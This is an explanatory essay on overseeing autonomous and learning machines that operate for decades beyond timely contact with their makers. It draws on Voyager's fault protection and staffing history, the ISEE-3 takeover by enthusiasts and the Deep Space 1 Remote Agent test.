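# Governing AI systems that run for decades out of contact with their makers

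## What it means for a machine to be out of contact

A machine is out of contact when the people responsible for it cannot learn what it is doing, or cannot get an instruction to it, soon enough to make a difference. Instruments on the sea floor and vehicles under polar ice work out of contact, and space probes have done so since the 1960s. Engineers wrote most of these machines' behaviour in advance, so they could predict fairly well what a machine would do unobserved. AI systems are harder to predict because they can pick their own course of action, and some also change their behaviour as they gather experience. Anyone who sends such a system somewhere remote for decades therefore has to make many decisions before departure that people would normally make along the way.

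The *originator* of a system is the person, company or state that built and sent it and on whose behalf it acts. A system is in *isolation* when its originator cannot observe or command it in time to affect what it does. Isolation therefore depends on the pace of events as well as on distance. Controllers on Earth can help a Mars orbiter whose orbit is sinking over several months, but they cannot respond in time if its fuel line bursts.

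### Round-trip times

The *round-trip time* is the shortest possible time between sending a message to a system and receiving a reply. Radio travels at the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second, so distance sets a minimum round-trip time that better transmitters or computers cannot reduce.

A signal takes 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, according to NASA, so a round trip takes a little over 2.5 seconds. Real links are slower. *The Impact of Delayed Communication on NASA's Human-Systems Operations* (Parisi, McTigue and colleagues, 2024) gives a round trip of about 3 seconds for the Apollo landings and a projected 4 to 14 seconds for Artemis, NASA's current lunar programme. The distance is the same, so the extra seconds presumably come from the relays and equipment along the way.

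The signal delay to Mars varies because both planets move. At their theoretical closest approach of 54.6 million kilometres, a signal takes about 3 minutes each way, according to the astronomy site Universe Today. For the greatest distance, Parisi and colleagues give 22 minutes each way, while the European Space Agency's *Adventures in time and space* gives 25. Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft, has been 24 hours away by radio since 18 November 2026. Its project manager, Suzanne Dodd, told Strickland (2025), in *Voyager 1 will reach one light-day from Earth in 2026*, that a greeting sent from Earth at 8 a.m. on Monday would get an answer at about 8 a.m. on Wednesday. Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is about 1,550 times farther away than Voyager 1.

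| Location of the machine | One way | Round trip | Complete exchanges that fit in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 1.3 seconds | about 2.5 seconds | about 12 million |
| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 6 to 44 minutes | 12,000 to 88,000 |
| Voyager 1 | 24 hours | 48 hours | about 180 |
| Proxima Centauri | about 4.25 years | about 8.5 years | one every 8.5 years |

The last column assumes that the originator waits for each answer before sending the next question, as people usually do when working through a fault they do not understand.

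### When events outrun the reply

NASA's rover Curiosity landed on Mars in August 2012. ESA's *Spacecraft event time vs. Earth receive time*, a post from the eve of the landing, gives the one-way signal delay that day as 13 minutes and 48 seconds. The descent through the atmosphere took about seven minutes, so when the first news of it reached Earth, the rover had already been on the ground for nearly seven minutes. If its parachute had torn, a command sent as soon as controllers learned of it would have arrived more than 20 minutes after the crash.

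The arithmetic is general. Suppose something goes wrong at the machine and becomes irreversible after a time *h*. The news takes a time *d* to reach home, people need a time *c* to understand it and decide, and their command takes *d* again to travel back. They can help only if

2*d* + *c* < *h*.

For Curiosity, 2*d* was 27 minutes and 36 seconds and *h* was a few minutes, so *c* did not matter. In other cases, *c* can be the largest term. The Voyager team listens to Voyager 1 daily but sends commands weekly, so in routine operation a correction may take effect more than a week after the fault. Signals take two days of that time to travel both ways.

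ESA loaded all commands onto its orbiter, Mars Express, beforehand and let it operate on its own during the landing. ESA spacecraft ordinarily run this way, following chains of commands for days or even weeks at a time, with almost nothing done in real time.

Crewed spaceflight shows how much help a spacecraft loses when communication is delayed. Parisi and colleagues describe a Mission Control in which 15 to 20 specialists watch the spacecraft from the front room and, during the day, a wider network of more than 80 people is ready to handle anything unexpected. Nearly all the creative problem-solving happens on the ground, and they argue that this work has to move to the crew as the delay grows. On an uncrewed machine, the onboard software must do any work the ground cannot do in time, or that work goes undone.

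### Four degrees of isolation

In *delayed contact*, messages pass in both directions but arrive late. The originator can still track and correct slow problems, such as a bearing that is wearing out or a badly chosen survey plan.

*Intermittent contact* adds periods when nothing gets through. Parisi and colleagues note that the Sun blocks communication for nearly two weeks when it stands between Earth and Mars. Engineers know the dates years ahead and can send instructions to cover the gap. Unplanned gaps are worse. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day* that Voyager 1 went silent for 48 hours in October 2026 and then resumed transmission by itself.

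*One-way contact* takes two forms. If the machine's transmitter fails, the originator can send commands but cannot see their results, so each new instruction rests on a guess about what the last one did. If the receiver fails, the originator can watch a mistake unfold but do nothing about it. In real cases, the loss is often partial. Since 14 November 2026, Voyager 1 has sent only its carrier signal, the radio wave that normally conveys data. Engineers could use the signal to help confirm the probe's distance, but they received no engineering data and were still looking for the cause at the end of the month.

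With *no contact*, everything depends on what the originator put aboard before the last message. Dodd expects Voyager 1 to reach this state one day.

A system can move from one degree of isolation to another while working, and it may be unable to tell which one it is in. A lack of signal looks the same whether the Sun is in the way, the receiver has broken, or nobody is left to transmit.

### Where isolation occurs

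Distance limits contact with machines in deep space, but under water the limit is seawater, which absorbs ordinary radio within a short distance. Machines on the sea floor therefore communicate mostly by sound, which travels at about 1,500 metres a second. A sound signal from a depth of four kilometres takes about 2.7 seconds to reach the surface, roughly as long as a radio signal takes to reach the Moon and return. That delay is harmless, but sound carries little data, and a ship or buoy has to be overhead to pick it up. Contact is even harder with a vehicle under an ice shelf, because it cannot come up to report and nobody can go down to fetch it.

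At polar stations and sealed nuclear sites, the originator may be able to observe and command a machine but not replace a part. An unstaffed station on the Antarctic plateau may keep a satellite link through the winter while no aircraft can land there for months. A cable may carry data out of a sealed nuclear vault, but radiation and concrete keep people from going in. Deep space usually prevents both communication and repair, so it provides the clearest cases of a machine out of contact.

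### Automation, autonomy and learning

How much isolation matters depends on what the machine does when left alone. Fong (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, a NASA presentation, distinguishes automation from autonomy. *Automation* replaces human labour with a device that still needs command and control, such as a pre-planned set of instructions. *Autonomy* is the ability to achieve goals independently of external control. Fong observes that most robotic space missions rely on automation, but that Curiosity is autonomous when it uses stereo cameras to find its own way from one point to another. One reason he gives for autonomy is that decisions have to be made faster than communication allows, as the Curiosity landing illustrates.

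*Learning*, or changing with experience, is separate from autonomy. Fong's taxonomy lists it as one function alongside planning and fault diagnosis, so a system can be autonomous without it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies whose definition of AI many governments use, also treats the two as separate scales, on which AI systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment".

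Automated, autonomous and learning probes respond differently to a failing battery. An automated probe turns off a heater when the voltage drops below a threshold that an engineer chose. An autonomous probe compares several ways to keep its mission going, such as shutting down an instrument, postponing a transmission or turning its solar panels. A learning probe also updates its model of how the battery behaves in the cold, so it may respond to the same voltage differently in its tenth year than in its first. A language model with fixed parameters also learns in this sense if it keeps a growing file of notes, because its earlier notes affect what it does next.

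Learning can help a machine handle conditions nobody foresaw. But people usually trust a machine they can't observe because somebody tested it before it left. That reason weakens if the machine learns, because after ten years of learning it is no longer quite the system that passed the tests.

### What decades add

Everything so far would apply to a mission of one month. A longer mission brings a second problem, which a formal definition of autonomy helps to explain. *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy* calls a system autonomous with respect to a set of goals *G*, under a set of uncertainties *U*, if it can achieve those goals under those uncertainties by itself. Adding to *U* can shrink the set of control policies that achieve *G* whatever in *U* happens, but never enlarge it. If *U* grows large enough, the set is empty, and no software can make the system autonomous for those goals.

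*U* grows with time, because a machine that has to last fifty years faces everything that could happen in its first week, and later also worn-out parts, fading power and combinations of failures that no engineer listed. Voyager 1 launched with about 470 watts of power and now has a little more than 210, enough to run two of its ten instruments, according to CBS News' *Voyager 1 probe now a full "light day" from Earth*. A machine can therefore be autonomous for a week but not for a decade, even with the same software and goals.

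Time also changes what people at home want, which the definition doesn't cover because it takes *G* as given. Staff leave, and the reasons for old design choices are often lost. Thirteen people now look after the two Voyagers, three of them full time. Organisations can also dissolve, as the Soviet Union did in 1991 after landing probes on Venus in the 1970s. Laws and definitions change too. A company that wrote instructions for a remote machine in 1976 had no AI law to consult, and the OECD has already had to revise its definition of an AI system. If the originator's country later prohibits what the machine was sent to do, a machine that works exactly as designed can keep doing it.

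Long delay makes both difficulties worse. An originator who exchanges messages with a machine at Proxima Centauri for fifty years, and waits for each reply before sending the next message, receives five answers. The person who asked a question may well have retired before the answer arrives.

### Who oversees, who may update, what the machine decides

Three questions therefore confront anyone who plans such a system.

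The originator oversees the machine at first, but over decades the task may pass to a *steward*, whoever takes over responsibility after the originator is gone. Somebody has to name the steward, pay for the listening station and keep the knowledge needed to interpret the machine's signals. The Outer Space Treaty requires states to provide continuing supervision of private activities in space, which is hard to do when the latest report is four years old.

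A channel for updates is the main remedy when laws change or mistakes are discovered, but it also gives access to anyone who obtains the codes, including a successor whom the originator would never have trusted. Even an update sent in good faith is based on an old report, because the report takes years to arrive and the update takes as long to travel back. At Proxima Centauri, the update would reach a machine 8.5 years older than the one described in the report, and possibly a rather different one if the machine learns.

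A machine's *mandate* is the goals and limits it receives before it leaves, and its *discretion* is the range of choices the mandate leaves open. A machine with little discretion may be unable to fix a fault that a small departure from its instructions would cure. If it has a lot of discretion, the originator depends on its goals staying the same for decades with nobody there to check. Weakening oversight or the update channel leaves more decisions to the machine, whether or not anyone intended that.

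### The state of the evidence

No learning AI system has yet run alone for decades. None of the kind now in use could have, because the deep neural networks behind them came into wide use only in the 2010s. Universe Today's *Can the Computer for an Interstellar Mission Stay Sane?*, an article on a review by the engineer Alex Ellery, concludes that there is no way to test how an advanced AI would respond over an interstellar voyage. This is true of the full voyage, but researchers can test parts of it by running a system for months, speeding up its clock in simulation, or deliberately cutting its link. Even with human crews, such work has stopped well short of the hard cases. Of the 22 experimental papers that met the criteria of Parisi and colleagues, four studied problem-solving under a Mars-like delay, and all four used a delay of five minutes each way rather than the full 22 minutes.

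The available evidence is indirect. Old spacecraft have lasted for decades, but they do not learn. AI agents choose and adapt, but over far shorter periods and usually with people nearby. Flight tests of self-directed spacecraft fall somewhere between the two. The only evidence that bears on long life and learning together comes from design studies of unbuilt machines, theories of delegation, space law, and records of what people did when they had to entrust something to an agent, or to a future, that they could not reach.

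## The operating record of old spacecraft

The twin Voyager spacecraft, which left Earth in 1977, are the longest case on record of people operating machines from a growing distance. Each carries three small computers. The command computer runs the schedule and responds to faults, the attitude computer keeps the antenna pointed at Earth, and the data computer collects and formats measurements for transmission.

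After Voyager 2 passed Neptune in 1989, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory prepared both Voyagers to operate for at least 30 more years with fewer people and as few commands as possible. *Voyager Interstellar Mission* (Matsumoto, 2016) describes how that plan fared over its first 25 years. Matsumoto was the engineer for Voyager's fault protection, the onboard routines that detect a failure and respond without waiting for commands from Earth.

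### A schedule that repeats itself

During the flybys, the Voyager team sent a new list of commands every few days. Since 1990 each Voyager has run a *baseline sequence*, a programme of observations that restarts itself every year. Under the sequence used in the 1990s, each spacecraft transmitted measurements continuously, recorded a sample of plasma waves every week and rolled every three months to calibrate its magnetometer. The baseline continues without new commands, and engineers can add one-off activities by sending a short extra sequence.

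*Voyager Approach to Maintaining Science Data Acquisition*, a 1997 JPL planning document, lists fewer than 1,700 words of memory for the schedule and the antenna's pointing data combined, where each word holds one instruction or number. Repeating observations saves memory because a repeated observation takes up hardly more of that space than a single one.

Voyager's baseline shifts its events about four minutes earlier each day, because an antenna on Earth comes into line with the spacecraft that much earlier. At the start of every seventh year, it moves everything back by a week to keep delicate manoeuvres away from Thanksgiving and Christmas. Small errors still built up, and engineers had to realign the schedule on Voyager 1 in 2006 and on Voyager 2 in 2009.

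The antenna also has to follow Earth around the Sun. Seen from Voyager 1 today, Earth stays within about a third of a degree of the Sun, and engineers can compute its position decades ahead. In 1989 they loaded as many pointing instructions as the memory would hold, enough to last until 2020 on Voyager 1 and 2017 on Voyager 2. By 2009 the spacecraft had used many of those instructions, and the team filled the space with new ones that run to 2030.

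Power was much harder to predict. The plutonium generators lose about 4 watts a year, so engineers also stored dates on which the spacecraft would shut equipment down. In 1997 the stored dates for shutting down the gyroscopes were January 2004 on Voyager 2 and January 2007 on Voyager 1. The team later postponed both. Voyager 2 used its gyroscopes in normal operation until March 2016, and Matsumoto expected Voyager 1 to have enough power for them until early 2017. If either spacecraft had lost its command link in 1998, it would have shut down its gyroscopes about a decade too soon, because nobody could have corrected the forecast.

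### Responding to faults

According to Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft*, JPL generally has onboard software handle a fault only when people could not respond in time or when a response from the ground would be impractical. On the Cassini probe at Saturn, for example, if a valve failed to close after a pressure adjustment, the tanks could reach a catastrophic pressure before the first abnormal reading got to Earth. People on the ground diagnose the fault in every case.

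An onboard monitor compares a sensor reading with a threshold that engineers chose. Often it also counts how many readings in a row cross the threshold, so that a brief glitch does not trigger a response. If the fault persists, the computer runs a prewritten response. On most JPL spacecraft the general-purpose response is safe mode, which turns off non-essential equipment, rotates the spacecraft to an orientation where it will neither overheat nor freeze, stops the current command sequence and waits.

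Safe mode helps meet the condition 2*d* + *c* < *h* by lengthening *h*, the time before the damage becomes irreversible. Voyager's engineers have had to lengthen *h* repeatedly, because growing distance increased the signal delay *d* and staff cuts increased the decision time *c*. For example, an onboard timer that counts down to turning the spacecraft towards the Sun used to allow two days and now allows 30. Matsumoto attributes the change to signal delay, a smaller team and scarcer antenna time.

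When a Voyager command computer detected certain errors in itself, its original routine stopped every sequence, including the pointing instructions, and waited for help. That suited the flybys, when people were watching closely, but on a spacecraft that might wait weeks for a reply, it risked leaving the antenna aimed where Earth used to be. In 1995 the team wrote and installed a patch that would restart the critical functions automatically, and they linked it into the running software in 2005 and 2006. Voyager 1 then relied on the patch for about eight years before its first real use in 2014, when one of the spacecraft's command processors hit an error and the patch worked as designed.

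### Six weeks of silence

Each Voyager has a *command-loss timer* in case it stops receiving commands from Earth, since no further correction could then reach it. The timer counts down from six weeks and restarts whenever the spacecraft receives a valid command. The team tries to send one every week, though it usually has no antenna time to listen for confirmation. If the timer reaches zero, the command computer begins switching between spare pieces of receiving equipment. It stops when a command gets through and keeps using the combination that received it.

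Under the 1997 plan, the search runs four times and then shuts off permanently. A *backup mission load*, a set of instructions already stored aboard, continues a reduced mission. It starts making changes while the search is still running. With a six-week timer, the plan works out as follows.

| Time since the last command | What the spacecraft does |
|---|---|
| 6 weeks | Starts its first search for working receiver equipment |
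| 8 weeks, or later if an extra sequence is still running | Cancels manoeuvres that would need later corrections from Earth and fixes its data rate at 160 bits per second |
| About 27 weeks | Starts its fourth and last search |
| About 30 weeks | Turns off what remains on its camera platform and sets its particle instruments for long unattended operation |

Engineers have since lengthened some intervals within the search, so the dates would now differ a little. The baseline sequence would then continue in its reduced form as long as there was power, and the antenna would follow Earth until the pointing instructions ran out.

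In 1978, after one of Voyager 2's two receivers failed, JPL wrote a backup load for the spacecraft to deal with complete isolation, and it later gave Voyager 1 one as well. Neither spacecraft had used its backup load by 2016, according to Matsumoto, and NASA's accounts of later faults mention no use since, so this part of Voyager's design has no flight record.

Morgan describes the usual command-loss response on JPL spacecraft as an endless loop that keeps trying equipment until a command arrives. Voyager's designers instead ended the search after about half a year, presumably because a fifth round of swapping was unlikely to fix a fault that four rounds had not. They also chose to have the mission continue when contact ends, where other designers might have it wait or stop. Both designs treat silence as a failure aboard the spacecraft, so if the trouble is on Earth, the computer swaps out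 working equipment.

### Sending a correction

Commands travel to Voyager at 16 bits per second. At that rate, engineers could replace all of the command computer's memory, about 8,000 words, in a few hours. A one-gigabyte file, which is small for a current AI model, would take almost 16 years to send. A newer spacecraft could carry a better receiver, but signal strength falls with the square of the distance, so anyone planning to replace a remote AI system's model would first have to check whether the link can carry it.

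A correct command can also do harm if the spacecraft's hardware is faulty. Since 1998, a faulty decoder on Voyager 2 has sometimes issued extra power commands along with the one that engineers sent. The first time, an extra command turned off part of the transmitter and cut all communication for two and a half days, until a command from the ground turned that part back on. After the problem returned in 2006 and 2011, the team rewrote one fault response to send dummy commands in place of power commands, although this makes a low-voltage shutdown more likely.

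In 2023, controllers sent Voyager 2 commands that accidentally turned its antenna away from Earth. The spacecraft resets its orientation several times a year, and Universe Today reported that the next reset, on 15 October, should restore contact. Before then, an antenna near Canberra, Australia, sent a high-power command that reached the spacecraft and instructed it to turn back towards Earth. Data began arriving again on 4 August, and SciTechDaily reported that NASA had re-established full communications. The scheduled reset was still a useful fallback because it did not require the spacecraft to detect a fault. After a bad update, a machine may be unable to detect that something is wrong, and a scheduled reset gives its operators another chance to fix it.

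### Memory faults

In 2010 a single bit flipped in Voyager 2's data computer. It took about two weeks to recover engineering data and another two weeks to recover science data. During the fault, the data computer failed to send timing signals to the command computer, whose schedule slipped by 2 hours, 35 minutes and 12 seconds. Engineers spent four and a half more months correcting that delay and synchronizing the two computers' clocks. Correcting the timing of the yearly schedule took even longer because other work needed the same people and antennas.

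Matsumoto notes that anomalies tend to occur when nobody is monitoring the spacecraft, so newer data may have overwritten some of the evidence by the time engineers look. This is one reason *c* can be so long. The 2010 repair took months, and the radio delay accounted for very little of that time.

Voyager 1 had a worse memory fault in November 2023, when its data became unreadable. NASA's *Engineers Working to Resolve Issue With Voyager 1 Computer* reported that the spacecraft was still receiving and carrying out commands, so the team could experiment on it but could not read the data it normally sent back. In March 2024 they sent a "poke", a command intended to make the data computer return a copy of its memory. The copy showed that a small part of the memory was corrupt (NASA, 2024). A single failed chip had made about 3% of the data computer's memory unusable, according to Space Daily's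 *In late 2023, Voyager 1 began sending unreadable data from interstellar space* (2026). Engineers moved the affected code elsewhere, transmitted the change, and received readable data on 20 April, after a round trip of about 45 hours.

That restored information about the spacecraft's health. On 19 May the team commanded the spacecraft to resume sending science data, and by 13 June every instrument still operating was returning usable measurements, as Popular Science's *Voyager 1 defies the odds yet again and is back online* reported from NASA's announcement. The computers' clocks still needed synchronising, as in 2010.

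Five months passed between the fault and the first readable data, though a signal's round trip took less than two days. The repair was possible because the spacecraft stayed stable, kept its antenna pointed at Earth and carried out commands. Engineers also had to be able to read its memory and know what each part was for. If a learned system failed in the same way, engineers could still get a copy of its memory, but they might learn much less from it about what the system would do next.

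### The data loss of November 2026

Voyager 1 has sent only a carrier signal since 14 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One Light-Day Milestone* explains that the signal's arrival shows the attitude computer is still pointing the antenna and the transmitter still works. NASA therefore suspects the data computer, which also caused trouble in 2023, and expected that finding the cause could take weeks or longer.

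The loss came less than a month after the 48-hour silence in October, and NASA is investigating whether the two are connected. In October a group of thrusters went offline and their backups came on automatically, according to JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* (2026). The signal returned before the team had sent any commands to fix the problem. As of 29 October, engineers did not know why contact had failed. Voyager's mission manager, Kareem Badaruddin, said it was the first time they had seen the spacecraft do something like this.

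Tangermann reported that no data had returned by 2 December. The October recovery is good evidence that an old machine can regain contact without help, but it tells us little about how, since nobody yet knows what went wrong. If the two faults have a common cause, the recovery may have hidden a problem that was getting worse.

### When the design's assumptions expire

Fault protection relies on assumptions about a spacecraft that can become false as the spacecraft ages. In October 2024, engineers turned on one of Voyager 1's heaters, and the fault protection system responded to low power. In earlier decades it would have shut off non-essential equipment, but the team had already shut off all of it except the science instruments. The system instead turned off the main transmitter and switched to a weaker one, from which Earth could receive neither science nor engineering data, according to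 SciTechDaily's *Inside Voyager 1’s Comeback* (2024). The team restored the main transmitter in November.

The routine saved power as intended, but the spacecraft had nothing left that it could switch off without significant loss. Years of sensible decisions to switch things off had changed the effect of an old rule, without any component having to fail.

Morgan says that JPL designs fault protection assuming that only one fault will occur at a time, which keeps the responses predictable. That assumption becomes less safe each year on an ageing spacecraft with worn thrusters, a failing star tracker and little spare power. JPL also does not normally require onboard fault protection to guard against design errors, operators' mistakes or sabotage, so someone on the ground has to notice those.

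People on the ground can also reconsider an old conclusion. Voyager 1's main roll thrusters, which keep it turned towards a guide star, stopped working in 2004 when two small heaters lost power. Engineers judged the heaters beyond repair and relied on the backup thrusters. By 2025 residue was clogging the backup thrusters' fuel tubes, so the team re-examined the 2004 failure. One engineer suggested that a disturbance in the power circuit had in effect moved a switch to the wrong position. Testing the idea was risky because the thrusters might fire automatically while the heaters were cold and cause a small explosion. On 20 March 2025 the temperature readings rose, and the main thrusters were available again, as JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Revives Backup Thrusters Before Command Pause* (2025) describes.

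In that case, the machine needed a new explanation for a 20-year-old fault, and nothing aboard could have supplied one. Designers would want an isolated AI system to do this kind of diagnosis, but the system would also have to decide alone whether to risk an explosion to get its thrusters back.

### Lost knowledge on Earth

About 50 people worked on Voyager when its interstellar mission began in 1990. By 2016 the team had shrunk to the equivalent of about 12 full-time staff, and everyone filled several roles. Many of the people who designed and built the spacecraft had died. Matsumoto lists disappearing expertise, including lost documentation, among the mission's main difficulties.

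The team also lost most of its ability to test commands before sending them. During the flybys it had a testbed, a laboratory setup for running tests on hardware. The testbed often broke down even before 1990, fewer and fewer people knew how to fix it, and it did not survive a move early in the interstellar phase. Of the three onboard computers, only the command computer had a simulator in 2016, so the team made all but the simplest software changes on that computer. The 2024 repair had to go into the data computer, which had no simulator when Matsumoto described the mission.

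Voyager's code is hard to work on. Over decades, different programmers used "all kinds of tricks" to fit patches into the same small memory, and Matsumoto calls the result extremely unstructured and prone to mistakes. Part of the code is in a language used only on Voyager, which makes it difficult to recruit younger programmers. After power became too scarce to use the gyroscopes routinely, programmers wrote a patch that lets the spacecraft use them in an emergency. The patch needed a large share of the memory because the original programmers had never expected anyone to change that part of the software.

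The team keeps nearly 200 tested command files ready for emergencies, and some of them helped after the 2010 bit flip. It stays on good terms with retired colleagues and keeps them informed so that it can ask them questions. It has no thermal specialist of its own, and when the experts elsewhere at JPL began to leave too, it built a computer model to replace some of their knowledge. Software also does part of the daily oversight. One program checks incoming data for alarms and contacts whoever is on call, and another compares the data with a simulation and suggests where to look for the fault.

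A spacecraft's condition doesn't show whether its operators still understand it. A planner who checked only the hardware might conclude that a spacecraft could run for another decade, even though the last person who understood its software was about to retire. The problem would probably be worse for a system that learns, because its operators would have to understand how it had changed as well as how it was designed.

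### One antenna

Only one dish on Earth can send commands to Voyager 2, a 70-metre antenna near Canberra called Deep Space Station 43. NASA took it out of service for repairs in 2020, when it was about 48 years old. Its transmitters had become increasingly unreliable, according to JPL's *NASA's Deep Space Antenna Upgrades to Affect Voyager Communications*. Before the repairs, the team put the spacecraft into a state in which it could operate without commands as long as nothing went wrong. Voyager 2 then received no commands from mid-March until 29 October, though other equipment could still pick up its data.

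The October test message also reset the command-loss timer, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *After long split Earth and Voyager 2 talking again*. The gap had lasted about 32 weeks. With a six-week timer and the 1997 schedule, Voyager 2 would by then have finished all four searches for a fault that did not exist and switched to its backup mission. The team presumably set a longer timer before the antenna shut down, which was easy because the outage was planned. If the dish had broken without warning, the team could not have sent the command to extend the timer.

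NASA took the same antenna offline again on 4 May 2025 and expected it to be out of use until February 2026, apart from short periods in August and December. Engineers had hurried to finish the March 2025 thruster repair before the shutdown. NASA must have regained a way to command the Voyagers by September 2026, because engineers replaced three of Voyager 1's devices with lower-power alternatives that month.

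Meanwhile, NASA lost the use of another large dish. Its 70-metre antenna at Goldstone, California, turned too far on 16 September 2025 and damaged its cables and pipes. NASA expected it to be out of service until May 2026, according to ISS Tracker's *Damaged DSN antenna out of service until May*. Goldstone cannot command the Voyagers, but antennas of that size help receive their faint signals. These dishes serve many other missions, so an operator who keeps a spacecraft alive for decades must also keep securing time on them.

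### ISEE-3 and its new operators

ISEE-3 is a rare case in which people outside the original organisation took over a spacecraft. NASA launched it in 1978 to study the solar wind, later sent it through a comet's tail, and ended the mission in 1997. Its orbit brought it back towards Earth in 2014. By then NASA had scrapped the transmitters it had used to command the spacecraft and had no plan to replace them.

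A group of enthusiasts raised money from the public to try to contact ISEE-3. In May 2014 NASA signed an agreement allowing Skycorp, a small Californian company whose founder was one of the project's leaders, to contact the spacecraft and, if possible, take command of it. The group worked out the command format from old documents, with help from people who had worked on the mission, and built a replacement for the missing transmitter largely in software. At the end of May they got a response through the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico. They fired the thrusters briefly in July, but an attempt to change the orbit failed, and they lost contact in September.

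The group was acting as a steward, but the originator, NASA, still existed and could sign an agreement. Getting permission was the easier half of the job, because an agreement could not supply a transmitter or explain how the spacecraft interpreted its commands. If the documents had been lost along with the transmitters, the group would have had permission to command ISEE-3 without knowing how to do it.

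### Why Voyager is an easy case

Voyager has never been isolated for long. In 2020, Voyager 2 went seven and a half months without commands from Earth, far less than the decades a remote AI system might spend alone, and its data kept arriving throughout. Engineers on Earth also made most of the major repairs, including the memory fix of 2024 and the thruster revival of 2025. The record therefore supports the modest claim that simple onboard routines can keep a machine stable for weeks or months while people work out what to do. No one knows how long such a machine would last if nobody worked on the problem.

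The sample is also very small and skewed towards success. The two Voyagers share one design, so their long lives are not independent results, and people study them so much partly because they survived. They also started with plenty of spares, and by 2016 both were using backup units for all their pitch, yaw and roll thrusters. A third Voyager with slightly worse luck in its components might have stopped transmitting in the 1990s, and engineers would now think less of the design.

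Deep space also suits a fixed programme, because little there reacts to the spacecraft and the most important thing it has to track, the position of Earth, is easy to predict. Later spacecraft carried software that could make its own plans, but each Voyager follows sequences and rules that people wrote, and engineers can read back its entire memory to check them. When NASA's aims changed from planets to interstellar space, people deleted the camera routines and loaded a new schedule. Nothing aboard can form a new goal or reinterpret an old one, so the absence of goal drift over almost 50 years doesn't show that goal drift is rare in machines that learn.

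## Flight tests and field trials of machines that decide for themselves

Since 1999, a few spacecraft have carried software that works out its own schedule from a list of goals, and one operated this way for more than a dozen years. Robotic submarines have also dived under ice where nobody could reach them. These trials come closer than Voyager to an AI system acting alone, though how close depends on what the machine could decide and how soon a person could step in.

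### The Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

In May 1999 NASA gave control of Deep Space 1, a probe for testing new technology, to a program called the Remote Agent. Its operators sent it goals instead of a timed list of commands. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) lists only two goals: spend an hour a day working out the probe's orbit, and run the ion engine for at most 12 hours.

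The Remote Agent had three main parts:

- The *planner* searched for a schedule that would meet the goals without breaking the constraints in its model of the spacecraft. For example, the camera had to point at an asteroid before photographing it.
- The *executive* broke each task into commands, sent them and checked their results.
- A diagnosis program called *Livingstone* compared sensor readings with the readings its model predicted for each possible state of the equipment. If something had failed, it suggested a repair.

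When no repair worked, the executive put the spacecraft into a safe state and requested a new plan from the planner. If the problem was too serious for that, the program would wait for help from Earth, according to JPL's *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command*.

Engineers could also take back control. Every message between the Remote Agent and the rest of the flight software passed through one small manager program, and a single command from the ground or from onboard fault protection would shut the Remote Agent off. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999) say in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that this tight control helped persuade the mission's managers that they could easily recover the spacecraft.

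The test began on the morning of 17 May, and the planner's search soon took a different path from the one engineers had seen in rehearsal. They traced the difference to a file of target asteroids that did not match the copy on the ground, which meant the planner had correctly solved a slightly different problem. Engineers then simulated a camera switch that was stuck on. The Remote Agent tried to turn the camera off, failed, and made a new plan that left the camera on. It also kept working while the probe was taking photographs and could not communicate with Earth.

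At about 7 a.m. the next day, some 20 hours into the test, engineers noticed that the Remote Agent had not commanded the ion engine to stop. They used the executive's low-level commands to collect information and then ended the test. By late afternoon they had traced the problem to a timing error that left two parts of the executive each waiting for a signal from the other, a condition called *deadlock*.

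The team wrote a patch and, within about 10 hours, designed and tested a six-hour experiment to cover the remaining objectives. The mission's managers approved the experiment but refused the patch, because nobody had tested it enough and the error was unlikely to recur in six hours. During the experiment, on 21 May, a message about the ion engine failed to reach the Remote Agent, so its estimate of the engine's state no longer matched the actual state. The mismatch was harmless, and the experiment met all its objectives. Bernard and colleagues had not found the cause of the lost message when they wrote their report.

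The deadlock is the more worrying of the two faults for an isolated machine. The spacecraft and the rest of the Remote Agent were healthy. The agent's parts regularly signaled that they were still running, but such signals do not show whether a plan is making progress. Engineers caught the problem because they knew roughly when the engine should stop. Without them, the probe would have needed another way to check that the plan was on schedule, and fault protection that could act on the result.

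### How the error got past testing

In 1997, two years before the flight, NASA researchers had already found the same kind of error in the Remote Agent. They examined part of the executive with a *model checker*, a program that works through every order in which a system's simultaneous tasks could run. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes five errors that it revealed.

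One flaw was in a background routine that watched for changes aboard the spacecraft. The routine compared the number of changes with the number it had already dealt with. If the numbers matched, it went to sleep until a signal announced the next change. But if a change occurred after the comparison and before the routine was asleep, the routine would miss the signal and stay asleep without responding to the change. Havelund and colleagues proposed putting the comparison and the decision to sleep inside a *critical section*, a stretch of code that other tasks cannot interrupt.

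The code that failed in flight lacked a critical section in the same way, but the 1997 study had not examined that part of the program. More than 300 hours of runs on JPL's testbed had never triggered the error, because it required an unlikely coincidence of timing. After the flight, a group that had no contact with the engineers debugging the program found the error quickly with a model checker.

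This is good evidence that exhaustive checking can find faults that ordinary testing misses, but the checking takes a lot of work. The 1997 group spent about 12 person-weeks reducing roughly 3,000 lines of code to a model small enough to check, and left out many details to get there. A large neural network would be much harder to reduce this way, because its behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numbers whose individual purposes nobody wrote down.

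The Remote Agent team also had to decide which known errors to leave alone. Every fix changed software that had already passed several rounds of tests, and there was less and less time to repeat them. A review board rejected 18 of 66 proposed changes, including six of the last ten. The team often avoided an error by arranging the experiment so that the conditions that triggered it would not arise. The makers of a system sent away for decades can do this for the first few weeks at most, because they cannot arrange the conditions it will meet later.

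Choosing the right tests was difficult too. For the planner, the team generated cases that covered every pair of values for the main settings. These cases exposed most of the planner's errors, but one failure depended on three values: how long the engine took to start, how soon the next photography session began and how far the spacecraft had to turn. Near the end, engineers worked out by hand the times at which the shape of a plan would change, and tested around those times. They concluded that the planner would fail to find a plan in time for about 0.5% of possible starting times, and wrote a procedure for people on the ground to follow if that happened.

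### Earth Observing-1

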